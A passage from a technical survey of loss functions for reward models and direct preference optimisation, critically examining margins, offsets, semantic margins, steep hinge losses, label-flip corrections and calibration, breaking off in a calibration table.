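where $u$ is the preferred response's lead and $m(r)$ is a margin that grows with the rating $r$. The developers found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart.

Larger margins did not improve accuracy further. Overall accuracy was 62.9 per cent with the larger of two sets of margins and 63.0 with the smaller. On pairs with the weakest rating, the larger set did slightly worse, at 54.3 per cent against 55.0. Margins also split the reward scores into two groups, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of scores and recommends work on reward calibration.

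*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because its benefit diminished with more data. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that most developers still keep only which response won, not the strength of the preference.

Ratings can enter the loss in other ways. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the loss on each comparison by a weight that increases with the rating. A reward model trained this way scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, ahead of those trained with the plain logistic loss or the version with a margin. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the scaled loss for that reason. Another approach converts the rating into a soft label, such as a 95 per cent probability of preference for the strongest rating and 65 per cent for the weakest.

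### A strong minority can outweigh the majority

None of these losses is guaranteed to put the majority's choice first. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer $y$ and rate their preference as the weakest, while 45 per cent prefer $y'$ and rate theirs as the strongest. The table shows the score difference that minimises each loss if the model can assign any difference to the pair. The margins of 1 and 3 are illustrative.

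| Loss | Weakest rating | Strongest rating | Minimising $u$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | no change | no change | 0.20 | $y$ |
| Margin | margin of 1 | margin of 3 | −0.21 | $y'$ |
| Scaled | loss × 1 | loss × 3 | −0.90 | $y'$ |
| Soft label | 65% | 95% | −0.49 | $y'$ |

At $u = 0$, a comparison with margin $m$ has a gradient weight of $\sigma(m)$, which lies between one half and one when $m \ge 0$. A minority with strong preferences therefore cannot outweigh a majority of more than two to one. With weights of 1 and 3, the scaled loss lets such a minority outweigh any majority of less than three to one.

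A developer may want this. If $y'$ avoids a dangerous error that some annotators noticed, their strong ratings carry information that is lost in a head count. But the loss then no longer targets ranking error, so results about consistency with ranking error don't apply to it.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that all three modifications are ad hoc because they aren't based on a model of how people assign ratings. The ordered logit model from statistics is one such model. It adds random noise to the true score difference and divides the result into ranges, one for each rating. The probability of the strongest rating for $y$ is $\sigma(u - c)$, where $c$ is the threshold for that rating, so its negative log-likelihood is a logistic loss with margin $c$. The probability of an intermediate rating is $\sigma(u - c_1) - \sigma(u - c_2)$, which falls again when the score difference becomes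 too large for that rating. A margin loss never rises as the score difference grows, so in effect it treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better".

### DPO with an offset

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a margin to DPO that varies between pairs. Its loss, ODPO, is $-\log\sigma(u - \Delta_r)$, where $u$ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the other response's. The offset $\Delta_r$ is a constant $\alpha$ times an increasing function of the gap between the two responses' quality scores.

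The derivation of the loss adds independent Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. The probability that the preferred response's noisy reward leads by more than $\Delta_r$ is then $\sigma(u - \Delta_r)$. When the offset is positive, the chance that either response leads by that amount is less than one, so the loss is not the likelihood of a two-way choice.

Their main experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and the logarithm of the score gap $d$ as the offset. The loss then simplifies to

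$$\log\big(1 + d\,e^{-u}\big).$$

The offset is negative whenever $d$ is below 1. In the ODPO sentiment experiment, a classifier gives negative responses a reward between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones a reward between 1.5 and 2. Two responses with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5 and have an offset of $-0.69$ or lower, while two with opposite sentiments have an offset between 0 and 0.69. The description of ODPO as requiring a minimum lead fits only the pairs with opposite sentiments.

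Much of the effect may come from giving near-ties less weight. At $u = 0$, a comparison's gradient weight is $d/(1+d)$, which is 0.67 for a gap of 2 and 0.09 for a gap of 0.1. DPO gives both a weight of 0.5. The classifier also decides which response wins, so the labels on each pair are unanimous, and the offset cannot change which order minimises the loss on a freely judged pair.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, varying $\beta$ and the size of the dataset. They then identified the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all the runs on the frontier with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs and 66 per cent of them with 7,500. In a similar experiment on reducing toxicity, it produced all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57 per cent with 10,000. With the smaller toxicity datasets,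 DPO hardly improved on the starting model, while ODPO cut toxicity by almost half.

These results favour ODPO when data are scarce, but ODPO is also given the size of each gap, and DPO is not. A DPO loss weighted by the gap would have been a useful comparison. In the sentiment task, models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when the offset was the logarithm of the gap, but needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward when it was the raw gap.

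The evidence from human scores is weaker. On a summarisation task with human quality ratings on a seven-point scale, GPT-4 compared ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures. ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of the comparisons. The standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result is more than two standard errors from 50.

### Margins from a reward model

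Mohri and Zhong suggest using a margin proportional to the gap between a teacher reward model's scores, which they describe as a form of knowledge distillation that makes the student reflect the teacher's confidence gap. But the exact minimiser does not reproduce that gap. If the teacher's scores determine every winner, the labels are unanimous and the student's score difference grows without limit. If the labels instead follow a Bradley-Terry model with the teacher's rewards, and each margin equals the teacher's gap, a teacher gap of 1 becomes a student gap of 1.65, and a gap of 2 becomes 3.86.

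A margin of this kind does preserve the order. Suppose the teacher's rewards are the true Bradley-Terry rewards and each margin equals the true gap. For a gap $g \ge 0$, the slope of the expected loss on a pair is

$$G(g,u) = \sigma(-g)\,\sigma(g+u) - \sigma(g)\,\sigma(g-u).$$

At any fixed $u$, this falls strictly as $g$ rises, and the same holds when $g$ is negative and the margin is $|g|$. This is the property required for the earlier dominance argument, so with unrestricted scores and independently drawn responses, the response with the higher true reward gets the higher score.

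Real reward models only estimate the gap. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from reward confidence to avoid the cost of human ratings, and reports better reward accuracy and downstream results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sets them from estimated preference strength. Adding this adaptive margin to all the data improved the reward model, but the margin alone helped little on pairs with strong preferences, because their scores already differed widely. Combining the margin with soft labels worked better on those pairs.

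*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses one moving threshold for every pair, the median log-probability gap across the dataset, and adds a penalty to the DPO loss when a pair's gap falls below it. The method also filters out doubtful pairs and mixes small and large gaps within each batch. On models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the full method raised win rates by an average of 3.4 per cent with length control and 5.2 per cent without it. Ru and colleagues say they downsample pairs with small gaps, but one printed formula for the filter keeps those pairs and discards the ones with large gaps.

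### SA-DPO and its theorem

Mohri and Zhong set the margin by semantic distance in their own method, Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO). They argue that a fixed margin makes a model invent differences between responses that mean the same thing. The SA-DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(wu - \tau\,\Delta(y,y')\big),$$

where $u$ is DPO's score difference, $\Delta$ is the distance between the responses and $\tau$ sets the scale. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. For code, they suggest edit distance instead.

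SA-DPO uses a smaller margin on similar pairs than a fixed-margin method does. Plain DPO has no margin, so SA-DPO adds one to every pair with a positive distance and does not relax the requirement on any pair.

Their Theorem 6.6 covers any pair-dependent margin $\Gamma(y,y') > 0$ and any non-increasing, non-negative $\Phi$ with $\Phi(0) > 0$. It concerns the weighted loss

$$\widetilde L = \frac{\Phi\big(wu - \Gamma(y,y')\big)}{\Phi\big(-\Gamma(y,y')\big)},$$

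and it gives the bound

$$R(s) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; R_{\widetilde L}(s) - R_{\widetilde L}^*(H) + M_{\widetilde L}(H) + A_\Gamma(H).$$

The gap $A_\Gamma(H)$ is the lowest weighted loss that the class can reach on each pair, averaged over pairs, minus the average lowest ranking error. As with a fixed margin, the best attainable losses cancel, so the theorem shows only that the ranking error is at most the average weighted loss.

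The SA-DPO training objective has no such weight, so the theorem does not apply to it as stated. If a model slightly misorders a pair that has a margin of 0.2 and unanimous labels, its unweighted loss is about 0.80 but its ranking error is 1. The unweighted loss can fall below the ranking error in this way whenever the margin is less than about 0.54. A valid bound for the actual objective is

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{\text{SA-DPO loss}}{0.693},$$

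which has the same constant as the bound for plain DPO. A known positive minimum margin would improve it slightly.

The missing weight also affects what the model learns when pairs compete for the same scores. The theorem's weight is 1.44 for a pair with almost no margin and 0.47 for a pair with a margin of 2. Leaving it out gives the second pair about three times as much influence, relative to the first, as it would have under the theorem's loss. Developers could easily restore the weight, since it depends only on the margin and not on the model.

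Mohri and Zhong argue that varying margins are better because the coefficient for a uniform margin, $1/\Phi(-\gamma)$, becomes very large if even one pair requires a margin near zero. But for the logistic loss, this coefficient can't exceed $1/0.693 = 1.44$.

### How semantic margins can reverse an order

Margins based on distance can reverse the ranking of two responses even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and scores are unrestricted. For example, suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 0.45, 0.40 and 0, and the three pairs are equally frequent. Suppose also that A lies midway in meaning between B and C, so the margin is 1 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 2 for B and C.

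| Pair | True preference | True log-odds | Margin | Minimiser if judged freely | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| A over C | 61% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| B over C | 60% | 0.40 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.12 |

The scores that minimise the total loss are about $(1.01, 1.12, 0)$, which puts B first. When each pair is minimised separately, all three score differences have the right sign, but the larger margin inflates B's lead over C more than A's lead over C. As a result, no single set of scores for A, B and C can reproduce all three differences, although one can reproduce the true log-odds. The scores that minimise the total loss therefore reverse the true order of A and B, which are close.

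A uniform margin of 1 gives scores of about $(0.81, 0.72, 0)$ and keeps A ahead. Any uniform margin does so here, because A dominates B. The dominance argument fails with unequal margins because it requires the same loss function for A and B against the same opponent, and here the loss for A against C differs from the loss for B against C. Margins equal to the true reward gaps would also keep A ahead, by about 0.06.

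Restoring the theorem's weight does not correct the order. The minimiser becomes about $(0.97, 1.03, 0)$, and the theorem then guarantees only that the ranking error is at most 0.97. The actual error is 0.434, and the lowest possible is 0.426.

Annotators barely prefer A to B, so the excess error is less than one percentage point. Smaller margins also reduce the effect, and with margins half as large, A leads by 0.005. On the scale that Mohri and Zhong use for UltraFeedback, margins of 1 and 2 correspond to cosine distances of about 0.29 and 0.59, both above the average of about 0.21. In practice, the pairs at risk are close ones whose members differ greatly in their distance from other responses.

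### Ranking accuracy with SA-DPO

Mohri and Zhong tested SA-DPO on two public preference datasets, using rank-32 low-rank adapters and five random seeds. They trained a Llama-3-8B model on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. For UltraFeedback, they chose $\tau \approx 3.4$ so that SA-DPO's average training margin matched SimPO's tuned margin of 0.7, and they chose $\tau$ for Argilla the same way. The table adds SA-DPO to the earlier comparison of DPO and SimPO on the same groups of test pairs, with ranking accuracies in per cent.

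| Dataset | Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback | similar | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback | most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Argilla | distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Argilla | similar | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

SA-DPO came first in every row, and its 5-point lead over SimPO on the most ambiguous pairs is much larger than the variation between seeds. The paper sensibly matched the average margin, but SimPO differs from SA-DPO in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varying the margin. Comparing SA-DPO with DPO at a fixed margin of 0.7 would have isolated it. The paper also gives $\beta = 1$ for SimPO and SA-DPO but no value for DPO.

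If the most ambiguous pairs are the ones closest in meaning, SA-DPO gives them only a small margin, so its loss on them is close to DPO's. Yet its accuracy on them is 11 points higher than DPO's. SimPO applies its full margin to these pairs, but its accuracy falls between the other two. The size of the margin on these pairs therefore cannot explain the results by itself. SA-DPO may have learned more from training pairs that are further apart in meaning, or the methods may differ in some other setting such as $\beta$.

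With the Qwen model, SA-DPO's score difference exceeded the target margin on 72.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 63.0 for SimPO and 58.0 for DPO. Mohri and Zhong treat a low margin satisfaction rate as a sign of a large margin approximation gap. But that gap depends on what the model class could achieve, not on one trained model's scores. Doubling all of a model's scores would raise its satisfaction rate without changing which pairs it ranks correctly. Such scaling seems to explain much of SA-DPO's advantage on Argilla, where its satisfaction rate was 9.3 points above SimPO's but its accuracy was only about 1.2 points higher.

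They then compared the Qwen models' responses to 200 conversational prompts. PairRM, a model trained to choose between two responses, chose SA-DPO's over DPO's on 117 prompts (58.5 per cent). If the prompts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 52 to 65 per cent, so SA-DPO probably does better by PairRM's standard, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. They did not make this comparison with SimPO, so it is unclear whether a fixed margin would have done as well.

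### The synonym test

Mohri and Zhong designed an experiment to show the benefit of relaxing the margin, but its results suggest the opposite. They trained DPO and SA-DPO (with $\tau = 5$) on the same 100 synonymous pairs.

| Method | Final loss | Typical score difference | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.170 | 1.70 | 85% |
| SA-DPO | 0.003 | 6.32 | 99.8% |

The paper concludes that DPO stalled because it pushed for a preference between synonyms, while SA-DPO relaxed the margin and converged. But SA-DPO separated the synonyms by almost four times as much as DPO did. If annotators have no real reason to prefer either response, the score difference should be near zero, and DPO came closer to that. SA-DPO's lower loss shows that it fitted the labels more closely, not that it learned to treat the responses as interchangeable.

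The margin is also too small to explain such a large difference. SA-DPO's final loss and score difference imply a margin of about 0.5. In a simple model of gradient descent, each step changes the score difference in proportion to the comparison's gradient weight, $\sigma(m - u)$. Under this model, if DPO reaches a score difference of 1.70, the same amount of training with a margin of 0.5 would reach only about 2.05, and reaching 6.32 would require more than 50 times as much. Real optimisers do not follow this model exactly, but a discrepancy of this size suggests that the two runs differed in something besides the margin.

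## Which losses cope best with limited score range and wrong labels?

Besides adding margins, Mohri and Zhong recommend replacing the logistic loss with one that grows faster on misordered pairs. Their main candidates are the squared hinge, $\max(0, 1-u)^2$, and the cubic hinge, $\max(0, 1-u)^3$. They argue that these losses give better guarantees when a model cannot produce large score differences. But a pair can also look misordered because the annotator mislabeled it, and a steep loss gives such pairs the most weight in training.

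### The margin-capacity profile

Let the score capacity $K$ be the largest score difference that any model in the class can produce on any pair. The ranking error is at most the shifted loss divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$. If no score difference exceeds $K$, the shifted loss is at least $\Phi(K-\gamma)$, so this bound on the ranking error can never fall below

$$\frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

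Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile and prefer losses for which it is small. The table gives exact values for $K = 1$.

| Loss | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 0.667 | 0.952 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.444 | 0.907 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.296 | 0.864 |
| Logistic | 0.452 | 0.617 | 0.950 |
| Exponential | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $a = 0.5$ | 0.495 | 0.735 | 1.000 |
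| Sigmoid | 0.538 | 0.830 | 1.000 |

IPO's squared loss has the same profile as the squared hinge here, because the two differ only when the score difference exceeds $1+\gamma$.

At $\gamma = 2$ the values agree with the claimed ranking of cubic hinge first, squared hinge and IPO next, and logistic loss last. The paper's approximation for the logistic loss, $1 - K/\gamma$, gives 0.5 instead of 0.617, and it gets worse as $K$ approaches $\gamma$. At $K = \gamma = 2$ it gives zero, which would rank the logistic loss ahead of the cubic hinge, but the exact values are 0.326 for the logistic loss and 0.037 for the cubic hinge.

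The ranking also depends on how the losses are scaled. Mohri and Zhong put $\beta$ inside the logistic loss but not inside the hinge losses. With $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 1$ and $K = 0.95$, the logistic profile is 0.097 and the cubic hinge's is 0.145, so the order reverses.

They also state that the profile of a polynomial hinge decays to zero as the margin grows, and contrast this with bounded losses, whose profile tends to 1. But for degree $k$ and $\gamma > K$ their own formula is

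$$\Big(1 - \frac{K}{1+\gamma}\Big)^k,$$

which tends to 1 for every fixed $k$. Raising the margin makes the profile worse for every loss in the table except the exponential, where the margin cancels.

More importantly, the profile compares upper bounds on error, not the errors themselves. Suppose annotators are unanimous and the model can set each pair's score difference anywhere from $-1$ to $1$. Every loss in the table is then lowest when the preferred response leads by 1, so the ranking error is zero for all of them. The profile still gives 0.296 for the cubic hinge and 0.617 for the logistic loss at $\gamma = 2$.

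A limited score range can affect the order when several responses are scored. Suppose annotators always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, all three pairs are equally frequent, and scores must lie between 0 and 1. The logistic, squared hinge and cubic hinge losses all put B at 0.5. The linear hinge loss is the same whatever score B gets, so a minimiser may tie B with A or with C. In this example the linear hinge does worse than the other three losses, which do equally well.

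### The best margin for a limited range

Mohri and Zhong also derive a best margin for the logistic loss. Write $\epsilon$ for the excess shifted risk within the class. Their bound is

$$\frac{\epsilon + \Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)},$$

and they find that it is smallest at about

$$\gamma^* \approx K + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\epsilon}{\beta K}.$$

The derivation assumes that the best possible ranking error is zero, that $\beta\gamma$ is much larger than 1, and that $\gamma$ is close to $K$. However, it replaces $\Phi(K-\gamma)$ with $e^{-\beta(K-\gamma)}$, which is accurate only when $\gamma$ is well below $K$. For $\beta = 1$, $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives a margin of 3.1, while minimising the bound directly gives 4.2. For $K = 1$ and the same $\epsilon$, the formula gives $-3.6$, but the best non-negative margin is zero.

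The formula also assumes that $\epsilon$ stays fixed as the margin grows. In the example with $K = 10$, the optimal margin lowers the bound from 0.0145 to 0.0031. But a larger margin also increases the shifted loss, so training may leave a larger excess risk. If $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $\Phi(-\gamma)$, the benefit disappears and the best margin is zero. The paper advises making the margin as large as stable training permits, because language models have a very large $K$. This advice relies on the assumption that $\epsilon$ stays fixed, which the paper does not test.

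### The comparison on HH-RLHF

To test the ranking of losses, Mohri and Zhong trained low-rank adapters on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They did five runs per loss, each with rank 8, a margin of 1, and 550 training steps.

| Loss | Final ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 71.6% ± 1.1 |
| Squared (IPO) | 94.5% ± 0.8 |
| Cubic hinge | 99.7% ± 0.3 |

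The paper does not specify whether this accuracy was measured on training or held-out pairs, but the figures look like training accuracy. On held-out pairs, 99.7 per cent would mean that annotators contradict the best prediction at most 0.3 per cent of the time, and the paper's test accuracies on UltraFeedback and Argilla all lie between 59 and 80 per cent.

A model can reach a high training accuracy by memorising wrong labels. Suppose 20 per cent of the training labels are wrong. A model that ordered every pair correctly would have a training accuracy of 80 per cent, while one that scored 99.7 per cent would order at least 19.7 per cent of the pairs wrongly. If the reported accuracies are training accuracies, they measure how quickly each loss fits the labels, and the cubic hinge's lead may or may not carry over to new pairs.

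Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation for DPO's result. All three losses used the same kind of adapter, and with the cubic hinge it ordered nearly all the pairs correctly. DPO more likely stopped far from its minimum. Mohri and Zhong consider 550 steps long enough to rule out insufficient training, but they trained their UltraFeedback models for 1,200 steps at five times the learning rate. When the scores are tied and the margin is 1, a comparison's gradient weight is 0.73 for the logistic loss, 4 for the squared loss and 12 for the cubic hinge. Some optimisers cancel constant factors like these, but tuning the learning rate separately for each loss would have made the comparison fairer.

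### How much weight wrong labels get

Suppose a model orders every pair correctly with a lead of 3, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. The table shows the gradient weight, $|\Phi'(wu)|$, on correctly and wrongly labelled comparisons, and the share of the total weight that falls on the wrongly labelled ones.

| Loss (no margin) | Right label | Wrong label | Share on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
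| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 48 | 100% |
| Exponential | 0.05 | 20.1 | 98% |
| Logistic | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $a = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 0.21 | 33% |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |

The cubic hinge grows steeply, which gives it a good profile but also makes the gradient from each wrong label about 50 times as large as under the logistic loss. Wrong labels therefore push a model that has learned the right order away from it more strongly, unless there are enough correctly labelled pairs of the same kind to offset them.

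With unlimited data, there may be enough. If annotators' labels flip at random with probability $p < \tfrac12$, the preference probability in the data becomes

$$\tilde\eta = p + (1-2p)\,\eta,$$

which is on the same side of one half as $\eta$. Every classification-calibrated loss therefore still orders freely judged pairs correctly. If the original preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, $\tilde\eta$ is still an increasing function of the reward difference. The logistic loss then keeps the right order with single scores too, provided that those scores are unrestricted and the dataset draws its responses independently. Random flips do their damage to the order through small datasets, restricted models and uneven sampling.

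However, flipped labels always distort the size of the score differences. When 20 per cent of labels are flipped, a 90 per cent preference looks like 74 per cent, and the score difference that minimises the logistic loss falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss for this distortion. If $\ell(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$ is the ordinary loss on a labelled comparison, their loss, rDPO, is

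$$\frac{(1-p)\,\ell(u) - p\,\ell(-u)}{1-2p}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, it equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. In the example, its minimiser is again 2.20.

Since $\ell(-u) = \ell(u) + u$, the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\ell(u) - \frac{p}{1-2p}\,u.$$

The correction thus adds a constant $p/(1-2p)$ to the gradient weight of every comparison. At $p = 0.2$ the constant is one third, so the weight stays above one third however far the labelled winner leads. Wrong labels cancel the effect of this constant over the whole population, but not in a training set with one label per pair. There, a flexible model can drive the loss towards minus infinity by memorising every label, right or wrong.

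An older heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), has the opposite effect. It minimises $(1-p)\,\ell(u) + p\,\ell(-u)$, which is lowest at a lead of $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, or 1.39 at $p = 0.2$. This stops the model from growing very confident in a single label, but it also shrinks the minimiser for the 90 per cent pair further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues also consider the plain negative log-likelihood of the noisy label, $-\log\big[(1-p)\,\sigma(u) + p\,\sigma(-u)\big]$. They reject it because its average over the label noise differs from the clean DPO loss. But if a pair's score $u$ can take any value, the minimiser is still the clean log-odds, because minimising the loss matches the predicted probability of the noisy label to $\tilde\eta$. The loss is also bounded, and at $p = 0.2$ its gradient weight is only 0.12 when a wrong label contradicts a score lead of 3. Its drawback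 is that it is not convex.

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to normalisation, and with good coverage by the starting policy, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap in average reward between the rDPO policy and the optimal one is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2p}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. Keeping the bound the same as without flips takes 2.8 times as much data at $p = 0.2$ and 25 times as much at $p = 0.4$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent, where the cost would be modest.

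The flip rate is hard to know, though. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. With one label per pair, a developer cannot tell a careless annotator from one who honestly disagrees. If no labels are wrong but the developer sets $p = 0.2$, rDPO turns a 75 per cent preference into a 92 per cent one, and for any preference above 80 per cent the loss has no finite minimiser.

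### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if $\Phi(u) + \Phi(-u)$ is a constant $c$. The sigmoid loss is one example. Under random flips, the expected loss on a comparison becomes

$$(1-p)\,\Phi(wu) + p\,\Phi(-wu) = (1-2p)\,\Phi(wu) + pc.$$

With a symmetric loss, label flips only rescale the risk and add a constant, so the best model in any class stays the best, and the developer does not need to know the flip rate $p$. Nishimori and colleagues base SymPO on this property. Generalised cross-entropy with $a = 0.5$ is bounded but not symmetric, so it lacks the exact guarantee.

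They extend the result to flip rates that depend on the label by arguing that randomly swapping the two responses averages the rates. This works if the error depends only on which response the annotator sees first. But their motivating example is an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality, and who therefore mislabels only pairs in which GPT-3.5's response is better. If 40 per cent of those labels flip and no others do, the symmetric loss gives pairs in which GPT-4's response is better five times the weight of the rest, even after random swapping. A restricted model may then learn the annotator's bias towards GPT-4.

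Bounded losses are also harder to minimise. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, initially zero. On three quarters of the pairs, the better response leads by $\theta$ and the labels are right. On the other quarter, it leads by $5\theta$ and the labels are all wrong. For every differentiable convex loss with a negative slope at zero, the average loss is lowest at a negative $\theta$, which misorders every pair. The average sigmoid loss approaches its lowest value as $\theta$ grows, and any positive $\theta$ orders every pair correctly. But gradient descent with small steps lowers $\theta$ from zero and converges to a local minimum near $\theta = -0.3$.

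### Experiments with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first trained a small image network to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. They drew 10,000 training labels from a Bradley-Terry model, flipped some at random, and trained for 100 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Loss | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
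| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged, $1-u$ | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The ramp loss, a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, and the sigmoid loss both did far better than the logistic loss at both flip rates. With unlimited data, random flips don't change the ranking that minimises the logistic loss, so its drop in performance probably reflects memorisation over the 100 epochs. Symmetry alone does not make a loss good, since the unhinged loss is symmetric but unbounded and did worst on clean labels.

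The differences were smaller with language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B for one epoch on 20,000 comparisons and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with reference responses. The ROPO row gives results for that method's loss alone, which is a mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
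|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback with 40 per cent of labels flipped, but it also led by 3.0 points without added flips. Some of that 3.0-point lead could come from errors in the original labels, or from something unrelated to noise. The scores are averaged over ten seeds for generating responses, which do not capture the variation between training runs.

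rDPO did no better than DPO here, even though it had the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, found it more robust than DPO and cDPO on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF. One possible reason for the difference is that rDPO mainly restores the size of preferences, which need not raise a win rate, and its gradients are noisier.

*PORT* (2026) also found that DPO deteriorates, with its score on the paper's SR measure falling from 0.45 at 20 per cent flips to 0.38 at 40 per cent. It tested a second kind of noise, in which the chance of a flip depends on the reward gap under a Bradley-Terry model. This is closer to real annotation, where people make more mistakes on close pairs. But if the resulting labels themselves follow a Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss already has the correct likelihood for them, so it needs no correction.

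### Logistic against squared loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, argue for the squared loss for a different reason, its curvature. Where a loss is nearly flat, a model can have almost the lowest loss and still be far from the best score differences. Let $z$ be the score difference before multiplying by $\beta$, $R$ a bound on its size, $c$ the curvature of the loss, and $C$ a measure of how well the dataset covers the best policy's responses. Assuming that one policy in the class minimises the loss on every pair at once, they prove that the KL divergence from that policy to a trained one with excess risk $\epsilon$ is at most

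$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}.$$

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss flattens out as the lead grows.

One experiment compared the two losses on summarising Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Performance improved at a similar rate with both losses at first. With the logistic loss it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. By the end, the average $z$ was about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. The reported curvatures, 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss, are with respect to $\beta z$. The theorem needs curvature with respect to $z$, which is about 0.000007 and 0.5 at the chosen values of $\beta$. With $R = 73$, the factor $e^R$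 is about $5 \times 10^{31}$, so the bound is useless for the logistic loss.

This is good evidence against long training with the logistic loss on a fixed dataset, but weaker evidence against the loss itself. At the minimiser for a freely judged pair, the curvature of the expected logistic loss with respect to $\beta z$ is $\eta(1-\eta)$, which is 0.24 for a 60 per cent preference and 0.09 for a 90 per cent one. The collapsed model had an average $\beta z$ of 7.3, equivalent to a 99.9 per cent preference, so it had probably fitted individual labels far more closely than annotators agree with each other.

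Agarwal and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, so a poor choice among those values does not explain its collapse. Stopping training at about 2,000 steps would have avoided most of the collapse.

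## Can a model rank pairs correctly and still misstate how strong the preference is?

Multiplying all of a model's score differences by three doesn't change which response it prefers in any pair, but it raises a predicted preference probability of 80 per cent to 98 per cent. This scaling doesn't affect ranking accuracy, but it does affect the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes far more than less confident ones. The loss on held-out comparisons can therefore rise late in training while accuracy stays the same.

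### A rising loss at constant accuracy

Suppose 1,000 held-out comparisons fall into two groups of 500. At every checkpoint, the model's first choice matches the annotator's in 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second. Only the size of the score differences changes, from half the correct size at the early checkpoint to three times the correct size at the late one. The stated probability is the probability the model assigns to the response it ranks first.

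| Checkpoint | Stated probability, first group | Stated probability, second group | Ranking accuracy | Logistic loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 55% | 67% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.091 |
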